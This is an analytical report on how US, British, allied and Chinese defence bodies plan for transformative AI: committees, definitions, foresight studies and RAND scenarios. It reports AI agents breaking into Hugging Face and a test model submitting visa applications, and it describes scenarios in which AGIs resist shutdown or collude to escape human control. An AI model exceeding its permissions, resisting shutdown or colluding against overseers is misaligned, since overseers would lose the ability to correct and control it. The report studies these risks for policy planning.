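# How navies and defence bodies plan for transformative artificial intelligence

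## What defence planners mean by transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy, science and military power about as much as the industrial revolution did. No armed force has such a system, but defence ministries, navies and the research organisations that advise them have begun to plan for one, with committees, written scenarios, crisis exercises and passages in fleet strategies. Much more effort goes into adopting existing AI, such as software that sorts drone footage or predicts when an engine will fail. The same offices often do both kinds of work, and their documents on the two are easy to confuse.

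Today's AI is already far ahead of what forces could buy three years ago. The research organisation METR rates AI models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as METR's tasks can measure. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of the company's own risk scale, for cyber capability. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed had needed human intervention. These advances matter to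 defence ministries because a system that can break into networks is a weapon or a hazard. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Navies also have to guess now what AI their next submarines will meet, because warships take decades to design, build and wear out.

### How far the official definitions agree

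Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Both terms compare a system with people, while "transformative" describes how much the system changes the world once it is in use. For a planner, a system's effect may not match its generality. A system that could only find submarines, but did so reliably and at long range, would overturn naval strategy without being general. An AGI so expensive that only a few data centres could run it might change fleets little for years.

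US legislators came close to an official definition of AGI in July 2025, with a Senate bill to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Pentagon. *119 S2604 IS* (2025), as reproduced by the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, defines AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The definition is loose because "potential" includes systems that have not yet matched human intelligence, and "most" leaves open which tasks count and who decides.

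In December 2025 Congress created a similar committee, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, as part of the annual defence policy act. The enacted text, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the term AGI several times but omits the definition. Negotiators had dropped the term from the committee's name, although DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) still used it in its headline. The committee is to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI.

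The wording allows "existing" to mean either existing when Congress passed the act or existing when the committee meets. Under the first reading, models released during 2026 may already fall within the committee's subject. Under the second, the threshold rises each time a company releases a better model, so no system available when the committee meets can fall within its subject. The second reading seems closer to the purpose of a forward-looking committee.

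British official usage sets no threshold for transformative AI. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) defines AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that may let machines perform tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. This definition covers most of what the ministry already buys. Only outside researchers plainly mention the more extreme possibilities. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of an expert workshop, mainly finds that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years (forecasts of the date vary enormously).

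Nobody could use any of the three texts to establish that transformative AI had arrived. One sets a threshold that a system might meet on its potential alone, another sets a threshold that may change, and the third sets none.

### "Super Intelligence" in US official texts

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) has further complicated the terminology in American documents. Signed by President Trump on 29 September, executive order 14434 requires federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump explained that morning that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era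 of Super Intelligence’* attributed the change to AI's unpopularity and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

Section 3 of the order, which defines "Super Intelligence", is the part that matters for defence planning. It gives the term the same meaning that federal law already gave "artificial intelligence", under a provision that dates from January 2021, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have defined, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A program that predicts when a destroyer's fuel pump will fail meets that definition. So would GPT-6 Astra and a machine more intelligent than any human, though the order has no separate term for the latter.

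*What's In A Name* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, advised companies that the order changes very little for now because it amends no statute and carries no penalty. The order could matter later, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition of "Super Intelligence" that reflects the capabilities of the newest systems. Only Congress could adopt the definition, and the order leaves open whether the proposal will be made public.

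The Navy adopted the new wording quickly. An October memo, quoted in *A ‘super’ rebrand* (Simkins, 2026), extends it to operation orders, wargame documentation and strategic assessments, where one would look for planning about advanced AI. The memo also covers new doctrine and tactics for autonomous or decision-support systems, according to *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026). Commands need not rewrite older documents, and they still cite statutes in their original wording. The same ordinary software will therefore appear under both names in Navy files for some years. Allied papers add to the confusion because an American order does not control the terms that the British and Australian governments use.

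On 13 November the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports the department's assurance that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships will continue without interruption, and Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) describes it as a change of name, not mission. The office supports the Maven Smart System, which the military uses in its operations, and a data system called the War Data Platform. In July, before the renaming, the department awarded an $821 million order for work on the platform that included data operations, cybersecurity and a service desk, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence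 Office*.

On 30 October the office in charge of SSN(X), the US Navy's next attack submarine, announced that it would seek concepts that "leverage Super Intelligence" to decide where equipment sits inside the hull. The Navy wants design software, but a reader who knew the term only from AI research might think it expected a machine smarter than any human to design the submarine. The Vanguard USA's *Navy seeks 'Super Intelligence' concepts for SSN(X) layout* (2026) points out that no system has shown such ability, and that the notice does not specify which tools would count. The competition that followed, with entries due on 7 December, groups "Super Intelligence" with digital and model-based engineering, according to Shephard Media's *US Navy opens SSN(X) design competition*.

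It would still be a mistake to ignore every document with the words in its title. The Vanguard USA also mentions that three US agencies have published voluntary practices for "super intelligence control incidents", and a control incident sounds much closer to the contingency that worries planners. The only safe way to judge a document is to check whether the system it describes exists and what that system is supposed to be able to do.

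### Strategies, foresight studies and contingency plans

The type of document matters as much as its vocabulary. An adoption strategy sets out how a force will bring existing AI into use. In the British strategy of 2022, for example, the Ministry of Defence gives its head office the job of setting AI policy and capability targets, leaves business units to pursue the forms of AI most relevant to them, and asks Strategic Command to make the results work together across the armed forces. These responsibilities apply from the day the strategy takes effect, regardless of progress in AI research, and people can carry them out fully without considering what they would do if a far more capable system appeared.

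A foresight study describes possible futures without committing anyone to act on them. The Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks as far ahead as 2055, and it warns at the front that its findings "do not represent the official policy" of the government or the ministry. Analysts can write more freely about an unwelcome future when nobody will read their work as government policy. The study's web page lists six drivers of change, 22 underlying trends and five hypothetical paths to a future world order. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that the rest of the British government now has a similar but more specific set of five scenarios for AI in 2030, starting with a "slow burn". Officials hope departments will share these as a baseline for long-term planning.

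A contingency plan prepares for a specified event and has an owner, a trigger, legal authority, resources and rehearsal. *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* (2020), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning manual, describes contingency plans as those that commanders prepare outside a crisis for hypothetical situations, such as a designated threat or a catastrophe. These plans can range in detail from a commander's rough estimate to a full operation plan that lists the forces and schedules their movement.

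The five tests below draw on that doctrine, but they were chosen for this report and do not appear as a list in the manual. The rehearsal test draws as much on how forces train as on how they write plans. Militaries have planned many times for evacuating citizens from a foreign capital, and this is an example of planning that passes the tests.

| Test | What it asks | In an evacuation plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
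| Owner | Who must act? | The commander responsible for the region |
| Trigger | What event sets the plan in motion? | The embassy can no longer protect its citizens and asks for military help |
| Authority | Who may lawfully give the order? | The defence secretary, on the president's behalf |
| Resources | With which people, equipment and money? | Named types of ship, aircraft and unit |
| Rehearsal | Have those people practised? | Marines run the evacuation as an exercise before they deploy |

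An adoption strategy usually has an owner and often has resources, but it lacks a trigger because it doesn't specify an event. A foresight study may describe the event vividly but have nothing else. An exercise can put officials through a crisis for which no plan exists, in which case it passes only the last of the five tests.

The trigger is the hardest of the five for transformative AI because the definitions don't identify an event that officials could observe. An embassy's request for help arrives at a known hour, but a duty officer couldn't check on a particular morning whether AI had come to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Reasonable experts would probably still be arguing about whether it had happened well after it had. Planners can instead choose a narrower event, such as AI agents that their operators can't shut down, or an intelligence report that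 a rival has a specific new capability. Officials could observe such events and rehearse for them. However, these events cover only part of what "transformative" means, and a ministry with a good plan for runaway agents might still have no plan for a rival whose laboratories had suddenly become ten times as productive.

Armed forces keep most contingency plans secret, which limits these tests. The tests can establish whether a published document amounts to a plan, but a ministry that has published only a strategy may also have a secret plan.

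### Who does the planning

Several kinds of body write these documents, and they differ most in whether they can give orders. A defence ministry sets policy and controls the budget. A service staff, such as that of the US Navy's Chief of Naval Operations, turns policy into instructions for a fleet. Under the October memo, for example, commands report to a branch of that staff, OPNAV N6, after checking their websites and presentations for the old terms. *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* (2026) adds that the same branch will follow the proposals for a new legal definition.

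The scientific bodies are further from command. A naval research office, such as the US Office of Naval Research, pays for science that a navy may need years later. A government defence laboratory, such as the US Naval Research Laboratory or Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, employs its own scientists to do the research and test the results. These bodies can tell a planner what a system can do, but they don't decide how the fleet should respond.

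Research institutes are wholly or partly outside government. In the United States, independent organisations run federally funded research and development centres on the government's behalf. The Center for Naval Analyses does this work for the Navy and Marine Corps, and RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs several such centres. Other institutes have no such standing arrangement. Some ministries do similar work in-house. The British Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures and Force Design (F&FD)* describes a Strategic Foresight Team that considers the coming decades with a network of partners abroad and publishes the results through *Global Strategic Trends*.

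An institute can publish a scenario about superintelligence without having to defend it as government policy, but it has no authority to assign a ship to deal with one. A commander has that authority, but normally needs someone more senior to have identified the problem and made it the commander's responsibility.

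## Who is given the task and what they must deliver

In the United States, Congress gave the task of planning for transformative AI to the officials just below the top of the Pentagon. The law specifies their posts, their duties and the date their report is due. Other governments have relied more on foresight studies and general defence plans, which give nobody a comparable task.

### From Senate bill to law

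Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota proposed the committee on 31 July 2025 in S. 2604. Congress put a reworded version into Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which took effect on 18 December 2025, rather than passing the bill by itself. The act kept the membership, deadlines and expiry date in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) but changed the subject. Rounds's bill is about AGI throughout, while the act, in AGORA's copy, mostly concerns "advanced" AI, with AGI as the extreme case. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, points out that an earlier version of the act still defined AGI, so negotiators had a definition available when they agreed on a text without one.

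Both the bill and the act list the same thirteen officials. The deputy secretary of defense, who runs the department day to day, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, chair the committee together. Six seats go to the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, including the Vice Chief of Naval Operations and the Assistant Commandant of the Marine Corps. Four go to the under secretaries responsible for acquisition, research and engineering, intelligence, and the budget. The last member is the head of the renamed Super Intelligence Office, whom the act still calls the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The secretary of defense may add others, including representatives of "innovation centers", which could bring in outsiders from universities or companies.

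The list leaves out the under secretary of defense for policy, who by law helps the secretary write the guidance for contingency plans and review the plans. It also leaves out the commanders who would carry out such plans, although the committee must study how advanced AI would affect them. The secretary can invite both, but the members Congress specified have more expertise in developing and buying systems than in planning operations.

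### What the committee has to do

The committee's broadest duty, which is new in the act, is to write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any in existence, and for reducing their risks. This is the closest Congress came to ordering a plan, but a policy can be very general, and the act doesn't require this one to name an event, an officer in charge or any forces.

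The committee must also forecast the technology "across multiple time horizons". Congress listed what to look at:

- the most capable current models, and "world models", which simulate how an environment responds to actions
- "agentic algorithms", which carry out tasks of many steps without waiting for instructions
- neuromorphic computing, which imitates the way nervous systems process signals
- ideas from cognitive science that might improve AI
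- the infrastructure that new systems would need, and new chip designs

The act requires more foresight than Rounds's bill, which covered only the "current trajectory" of these technologies. However, it doesn't specify how many years ahead the committee must look. The committee could comply by looking one year and three years ahead, which would help software buyers, or by looking past 2040, as submarine designers need.

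The bill required the committee to assess foreign rivals' progress "towards the goal of achieving" AGI, which assumed that they were pursuing it. The act requires the committee to assess how adversaries may use AI of any kind in their technology, operations and doctrine, and includes "any pursuit" of AGI as one possibility. The newer wording seems better, because a rival could gain a large military advantage by deploying ordinary AI faster than the United States does. But it also lets the committee write mostly about drones and targeting software and say little about AGI.

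The committee must analyse the technical, doctrinal, training and resource implications of putting advanced or general-purpose AI into the department's own networks. It must then write an adoption strategy that assesses how American commanders would keep oversight of "mission command", the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. If some of those subordinates were AI systems, a commander would need to know whether they had understood the intent of an order and be able to stop them if they hadn't.

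The strategy has to cover "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. Congress asked for an assessment of this capability but didn't require that it exist. The committee would meet its obligation even if it reported that operators could not reliably override an advanced system. The strategy's ethical and technical guardrails must preserve appropriate human decision-making only "to the extent practical", and the act lets the department judge what is practical.

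The financing provisions are narrower in the act than in the bill. Rounds wanted the committee to consider purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees and government-industry partnerships. These tools can finance a technology that nobody has built yet, and would have suited supporters of an AGI "Manhattan Project". The act calls only for "broad resource requirements" in funding, people and infrastructure, plus measurable goals that can inform the department's budget.

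Finally, the committee must analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop options and "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" against it, but nobody has to choose among the options. This duty covers only what adversaries do with AI, so it leaves out incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without direction from any adversary of the United States. Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and can't readily be stopped, fits better under the duties on risk and human override. The act never mentions it by name, however, so a committee that read its instructions narrowly could deliver a complete report without discussing it.

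The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises all six duties in one sentence about shaping the department's advanced AI strategy, analysing technologies and identifying resources. The sentence doesn't mention AGI or adversaries. This is a fair way to summarise part of a long law for busy readers in Congress, but it makes Section 1535 look like one more strategy for adopting AI.

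### Whether the committee exists

The act required the secretary of defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, fifteen weeks after the law took effect. The committee must meet at least every three months, a minimum that was not in the bill. By 31 January 2027 the deputy secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary, and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

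Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA* that, as of 30 June 2026, no public materials showed whether the Pentagon had met the April deadline for forming the committee or whether the committee had held a first meeting. They caution against reading too much into this, since the department has no duty to tell Congress or the public about either. The January report is the first thing the act obliges the department to publish.

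In March, before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff-level briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee. He suggested that the committee concentrate on competition with China. Basumallik and colleagues think that steady interest from even a few members of Congress could keep the subject among the department's many priorities.

If the committee did start in April and met only as often as the law requires, it would meet three or four times before its report was due. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Its members already have some of the most demanding jobs in the Pentagon, so they may well send subordinates, who can draft a report but can't settle a dispute between the services over money. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the department has used some similar committees to force progress on software modernisation and autonomous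 systems, but others have mostly served to show Congress that something was happening.

The committee would also have to work against the department's own AI policy. In January 2026 Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy, which states that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers and users intend. Kraus describes a "Barrier Removal Board" that the strategy created to remove whatever slows the department's adoption of AI. He expects that this attitude may also weaken the safety content of other work Congress ordered in the same act. If the steering committee's policy on advanced systems called for delay, the deputy secretary would have to defend it to the superior who signed the strategy.

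Less information is now public about the office that supplies the thirteenth member. By late November the website of the renamed Super Intelligence Office listed only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, whereas earlier versions had named other officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, also reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told her that the officer whose appointment had been reported in August no longer held the job and that several other senior posts were vacant. The Pentagon now withholds even routine facts about its AI leadership, which makes its silence about the steering committee harder to interpret, though none of this bears directly on whether the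 committee has met.

### What the next defence act would change

The bill for fiscal 2027 had not become law by mid-November 2026, so Section 1535 still stands as Congress wrote it in 2025. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, largely along party lines. Eight days earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. On 17 November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with the two parties divided over total defence spending and renewed military action against Iran.

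Both versions deal mainly with AI that the department already has or could soon buy. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the House version would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to operation, and a framework for approving and deploying new AI models more quickly. The Senate committee's version calls for a department-wide "ecosystem" for AI agents. It would also let the Pentagon set up a separate combatant command for autonomous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. If the Pentagon did so, the new commander would be an obvious candidate to take responsibility for a plan for runaway military AI, though the bill's purpose is to speed adoption.

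The incident programme would probably help planners most. A record of systems that exceeded their permissions or resisted correction would show which failures were becoming common, and the department could choose one of them as the trigger for a plan. However, the record can't reveal a rival's secret progress and would contain little about systems the department hadn't yet tested or bought.

Two earlier proposals directly addressed AGI. In March, With Honor (2026), an organisation that supports military veterans in Congress, listed them among initial submissions for the Senate's bill. One would add "threats posed by artificial general intelligence" to the responsibilities of the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The other would add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the department's annual report on Chinese military power. Together they would have made one official permanently responsible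 for the problem and set a yearly deadline, neither of which Section 1535 does. Basumallik and colleagues, who discuss both the steering committee and the 2027 bills, mention no amendment to Section 1535.

Congress can also press the Pentagon by restricting officials' travel. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds that the Senate's version does this until officials have met certain objectives. A similar penalty for a late steering committee report would be crude, but it would matter to the vice chiefs, who travel often.

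### The White House's Super Intelligence Force

While the committee remained out of view, President Trump created a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, with much publicity. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced it on 4 October 2026, a few days after the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. It is a task force of officials with no troops, and the "super intelligence" in its name just means AI.

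Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

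Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day deadline for its report to the president. Counting from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the steering committee's report to Congress. According to Hindustan Times, it will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. The Force will also look at risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. It has asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

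Michael has the Pentagon's most concrete job in the Force, which is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) and similar problems. The Force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Stan writes that the Force already had its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

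The government's power to enforce the warning is unclear. The White House's account of the meeting, carried by NDTV, mentions no discussion of new laws or rules, although the reported charter raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to notify. The government could still use existing law, and the Force plans a committee to coordinate the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and other agencies. Senator Mark Warner welcomed Clayton's appointment but complained, in remarks quoted by MeriTalk, that nobody knew what authority the new role would carry or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

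The Force and the steering committee overlap on the risks of advanced AI and on whether people can control it. They differ in whom they serve and what they can see:

| | AI Futures Steering Committee | Super Intelligence Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Created by | Congress, in law | The president |
| Reports to | Congressional defence committees | The president and his chief of staff |
| Main subject | The Pentagon's own use of advanced AI, and adversaries' use | AI companies, infrastructure and the public |
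| Report due | 31 January 2027 | 12 February 2027, counted from the charter |
| Public report | Required by law | No published requirement |
| Ends | 31 December 2027 | No published date |

Michael links the two because his post also carries a seat on the steering committee. This could work well, since warnings from companies would reach someone who helps write the Pentagon's policy on systems more advanced than today's. But the act does not require consultation with the Force, which did not exist when Congress passed it. Michael is also the department's chief technology officer, and Kraus notes that the same act expanded that job to include moving technology rapidly from research into operational use. He will therefore receive the warnings while under pressure to get new systems into service.

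Incident reporting could also become confused. If the House's programme became law, the Pentagon would track failures in the AI it uses, while Michael's system would collect reports from the companies that make the AI. The department runs commercial models on its networks, so a serious fault in one of them could be recorded in both systems. Officials would then need to agree which report counted as the alarm and who had to respond. Neither the act nor the published accounts of the Force assign that response to anyone.

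The Force's advantage over a Pentagon committee is its reach across government. An attack by AI agents would probably strike private companies first, and the Pentagon has little authority over them. But a president can dissolve a task force as easily as he created it. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

### How other defence bodies divide the work

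Published plans elsewhere are less likely to name AGI or the people who must prepare for it. Two of the clearest official references to AGI come from outside defence ministries. Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 called the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI serious. In April 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention both to developing AGI and to preventing risks. Translators also render the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI", so the Politburo may have meant systems like today's chatbots as much as a machine that equals people at everything.

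| Body | Document | How far ahead | Who must act on advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Department of Defense | Section 1535 (2025) | "Multiple time horizons" | Thirteen named officials |
| UK Ministry of Defence | *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) | 2055 | Nobody: the study is not policy |
| Australian Department of Defence | *National Defence Strategy* (2024) | Ten years, with a new edition every two | Nobody specifically |
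| New Zealand defence ministry and forces | *Defence Capability Plan* (2025) | Fifteen years, mostly the first four | Nobody specifically |
| NATO Science and Technology Organization | *Science & Technology Trends 2025–2045* | Twenty years | Nobody: allies decide for themselves |
| China's armed forces | *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019) | Mid-century | The Central Military Commission, for modernisation generally |

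The British Ministry of Defence divides the work among its futures centre, its head office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). None of them is required to respond to a warning in *Global Strategic Trends*.

Australia and New Zealand plan on shorter cycles. Their plans treat AI as one technology among many that their forces need, and neither mentions AGI. That omission is easier to defend than it looks for a small force like New Zealand's, because the country will not build the most advanced AI models and will probably learn of a breakthrough from an ally or a company. But a small force can still suffer the effects of a breakthrough, for example in a cyberattack on its ports, and it has fewer specialists to respond. Reviewing the plan every two years at least gives ministers a regular occasion to check whether its assumptions about AI still hold.

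NATO's science organisation looks further ahead and counts a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology among its main trends. Smaller allies could use a common forecast instead of producing their own, but the governments it advises each control their own forces, and NATO has no equivalent of a deputy secretary who could tell all the allies' navies to act on the forecast.

Open sources allow only a limited comparison with China. The 2019 defence white paper describes war as moving towards "intelligent" forms, in which AI shapes how armies sense, decide and fight, and sets military modernisation goals for 2035 and the middle of the century. It doesn't mention AGI. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, could assign the problem to someone without publishing anything, so the omission is weak evidence about what Chinese planners are doing. The absence of AGI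 from Australian or New Zealand documents is stronger evidence about those countries' planning, because their parliaments and auditors expect to see major plans.

### A committee, an office or an institute

Advanced AI might force a military to make some decisions that are too large for specialists. Suppose a credible forecast implied that the Navy should delay a class of ship and spend the money on defending its networks. An AI office could recommend this, but the Navy would resist, and only officials with authority over several budgets could settle the argument. This is the best reason why Congress chose a committee of deputies. The deputies' rank also makes it harder for the services to ignore the committee's conclusions.

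Members of that rank are unlikely to do the work themselves. Forecasting AI takes people who follow new models month by month, and a new model could make a committee's analysis out of date between its quarterly meetings. A standing office would have the staff to keep up, and would still exist in 2028. There is some support in Congress for this approach. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Pat Harrigan filed with the House Rules Committee, would rewrite an older law on the Pentagon's joint AI work and put the chief AI officer in charge of a continuing set of activities.

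The Super Intelligence Office may not be the best place for such a staff, though it is the obvious one. It mainly works to get AI into use, so it would have to warn against systems that it was also promoting. A standing office also doesn't guarantee continuity if its senior posts are vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that reorganising is normal but "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". It matters in the same way who is assigned to watch for AGI.

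Outside institutes can say that a favoured programme will be obsolete, and they don't need approval from the office that would lose money. They can also hire people who would never join a ministry. But a department can ignore their reports, and the institutes may not know what the armed forces can really do. Research centres with long-term government contracts have better access, but they also have to keep the government satisfied.

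A committee of deputies with a small permanent staff outside the office that promotes AI would probably work better, perhaps reporting to the under secretary for policy, who already handles guidance for contingency plans. Outside institutes would write the forecasts, and the committee would have to respond to each in writing, stating which recommendations it accepted, who would carry them out and by when. This would cost very little compared with the $1.15 trillion that the House's bill would authorise. The serious objection is that a new staff can become another of the Pentagon's many offices that produce papers. Requiring the committee to respond by a fixed date would reduce this risk but not remove it.

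Congress will soon be able to ask for something of the kind. The steering committee's report is due about four weeks after a new Congress convenes in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Legal 500 expects the leadership of the defence committees to change considerably and notes that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. After the report, the steering committee has eleven months left but nothing more it must deliver. Basumallik and colleagues argue that carrying out the findings in those months could matter more than the report itself, and that Congress will have to push for this through letters, hearings and briefings. Congress could also require regular briefings by law, as it did for the team that assesses the Pentagon's current AI models.

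## Writing scenarios for AI that does not exist yet

Anyone who plans for transformative AI has to describe systems that nobody has built. A forecast estimates what will probably happen and when, but forecasts about AGI disagree too much to support a single plan. When forecasts disagree this much, planners turn to scenarios. A scenario describes one way events could go, in enough detail for officials to consider how they would respond, and its author needn't think it likely.

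In 2025 RAND produced two of the best-known attempts, a list of five national security problems and a study of eight long-run outcomes. In a third, a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, an independent Canadian institute, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, took about 30 people through stories set in 2030. None of the three covers all the steps of scenario work, which are stating a decision, choosing variables and a period, writing the story, and naming warning signs.

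### Stating the decision

Scenarios are easier to write well when somebody has to decide something by a known date. A writer who starts from "How will AGI change the balance of power?" can't tell which details matter. "Should the fleet be able to operate for a month with its shore networks shut down?" is a much better question, because an admiral could answer it at a known cost and the best answer would depend on how the future turned out.

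In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee a question of the second kind. What would the government do if a laboratory announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans? Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had written the underlying paper that February. Mike Rounds chaired the hearing and proposed the Pentagon's AGI committee four months later.

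The five problems are:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change what wins wars, for example whether hiding beats finding or precision beats mass. States that adopted it widely could then gain more than the state that invented it.
- **Empowered non-experts.** AGI might talk an untrained person through making malware or another dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is a long way from building one, but AI agents might also do some of the work.
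- **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act as an independent party in world affairs, beyond human control, and resist attempts to turn it off.
- **Instability.** States might arm or attack because of what they believed a rival was about to achieve, even if they were wrong.

Mitre offered the list as a rubric for judging the next National Defense Strategy, and it suits that job. A reviewer could use it to spot that a draft ignored artificial entities, for example. But the list doesn't rank the problems by urgency, and a measure against one may aggravate another. Racing to build a wonder weapon before China does would add to instability. Putting AGI on every military network to benefit from a systemic shift would create more places to steal it from. To weigh these dangers against each other, a planner needs scenarios that include several of them at once.

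The other two projects have broader aims. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make policymakers think more widely about AGI, and deliberately makes no specific recommendations for each scenario. The Ottawa report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, describes itself as a starting point for discussion. These aims are reasonable for public work, but a ministry that adopts them will probably produce only another foresight study.

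### Choosing what varies

Pavel and colleagues read the literature, drafted some scenarios and tried them on 26 interviewees, who included AI researchers and former policymakers. The interviewees kept returning to centralisation, meaning how few actors develop AGI and control it. This became one axis of the study. The other is who gains power as a result. Two degrees of centralisation and four results make eight scenarios:

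| Who gains | Several developers in a tight race | One developer in the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** allies adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from rivals | **The New '90s:** Washington directs AGI with US firms, and rivals trail by more than a year |
| US adversaries | **Cold War 2:** China reaches rough parity, and each side arms with AGI | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI makes central control work better, and China exports it |
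| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** cheap AGI spreads to states, companies and criminals | **The AGI Coup:** AGIs cooperate with one another and escape human control |
| Nobody, because development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** after an accident, a treaty restricts AGI | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears permanent inferiority and considers war |

A list of assumptions follows each story, and these separate the scenarios better than the axes do. In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, while in the Wild Frontier it is cheap. In the Coalition scenario, AGI favours neither attack nor defence, so the allies can safely spread it. In the New '90s, it is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government keeps it under direct control. Developers solve alignment in both outcomes that favour the United States, but not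 in the AGI Coup.

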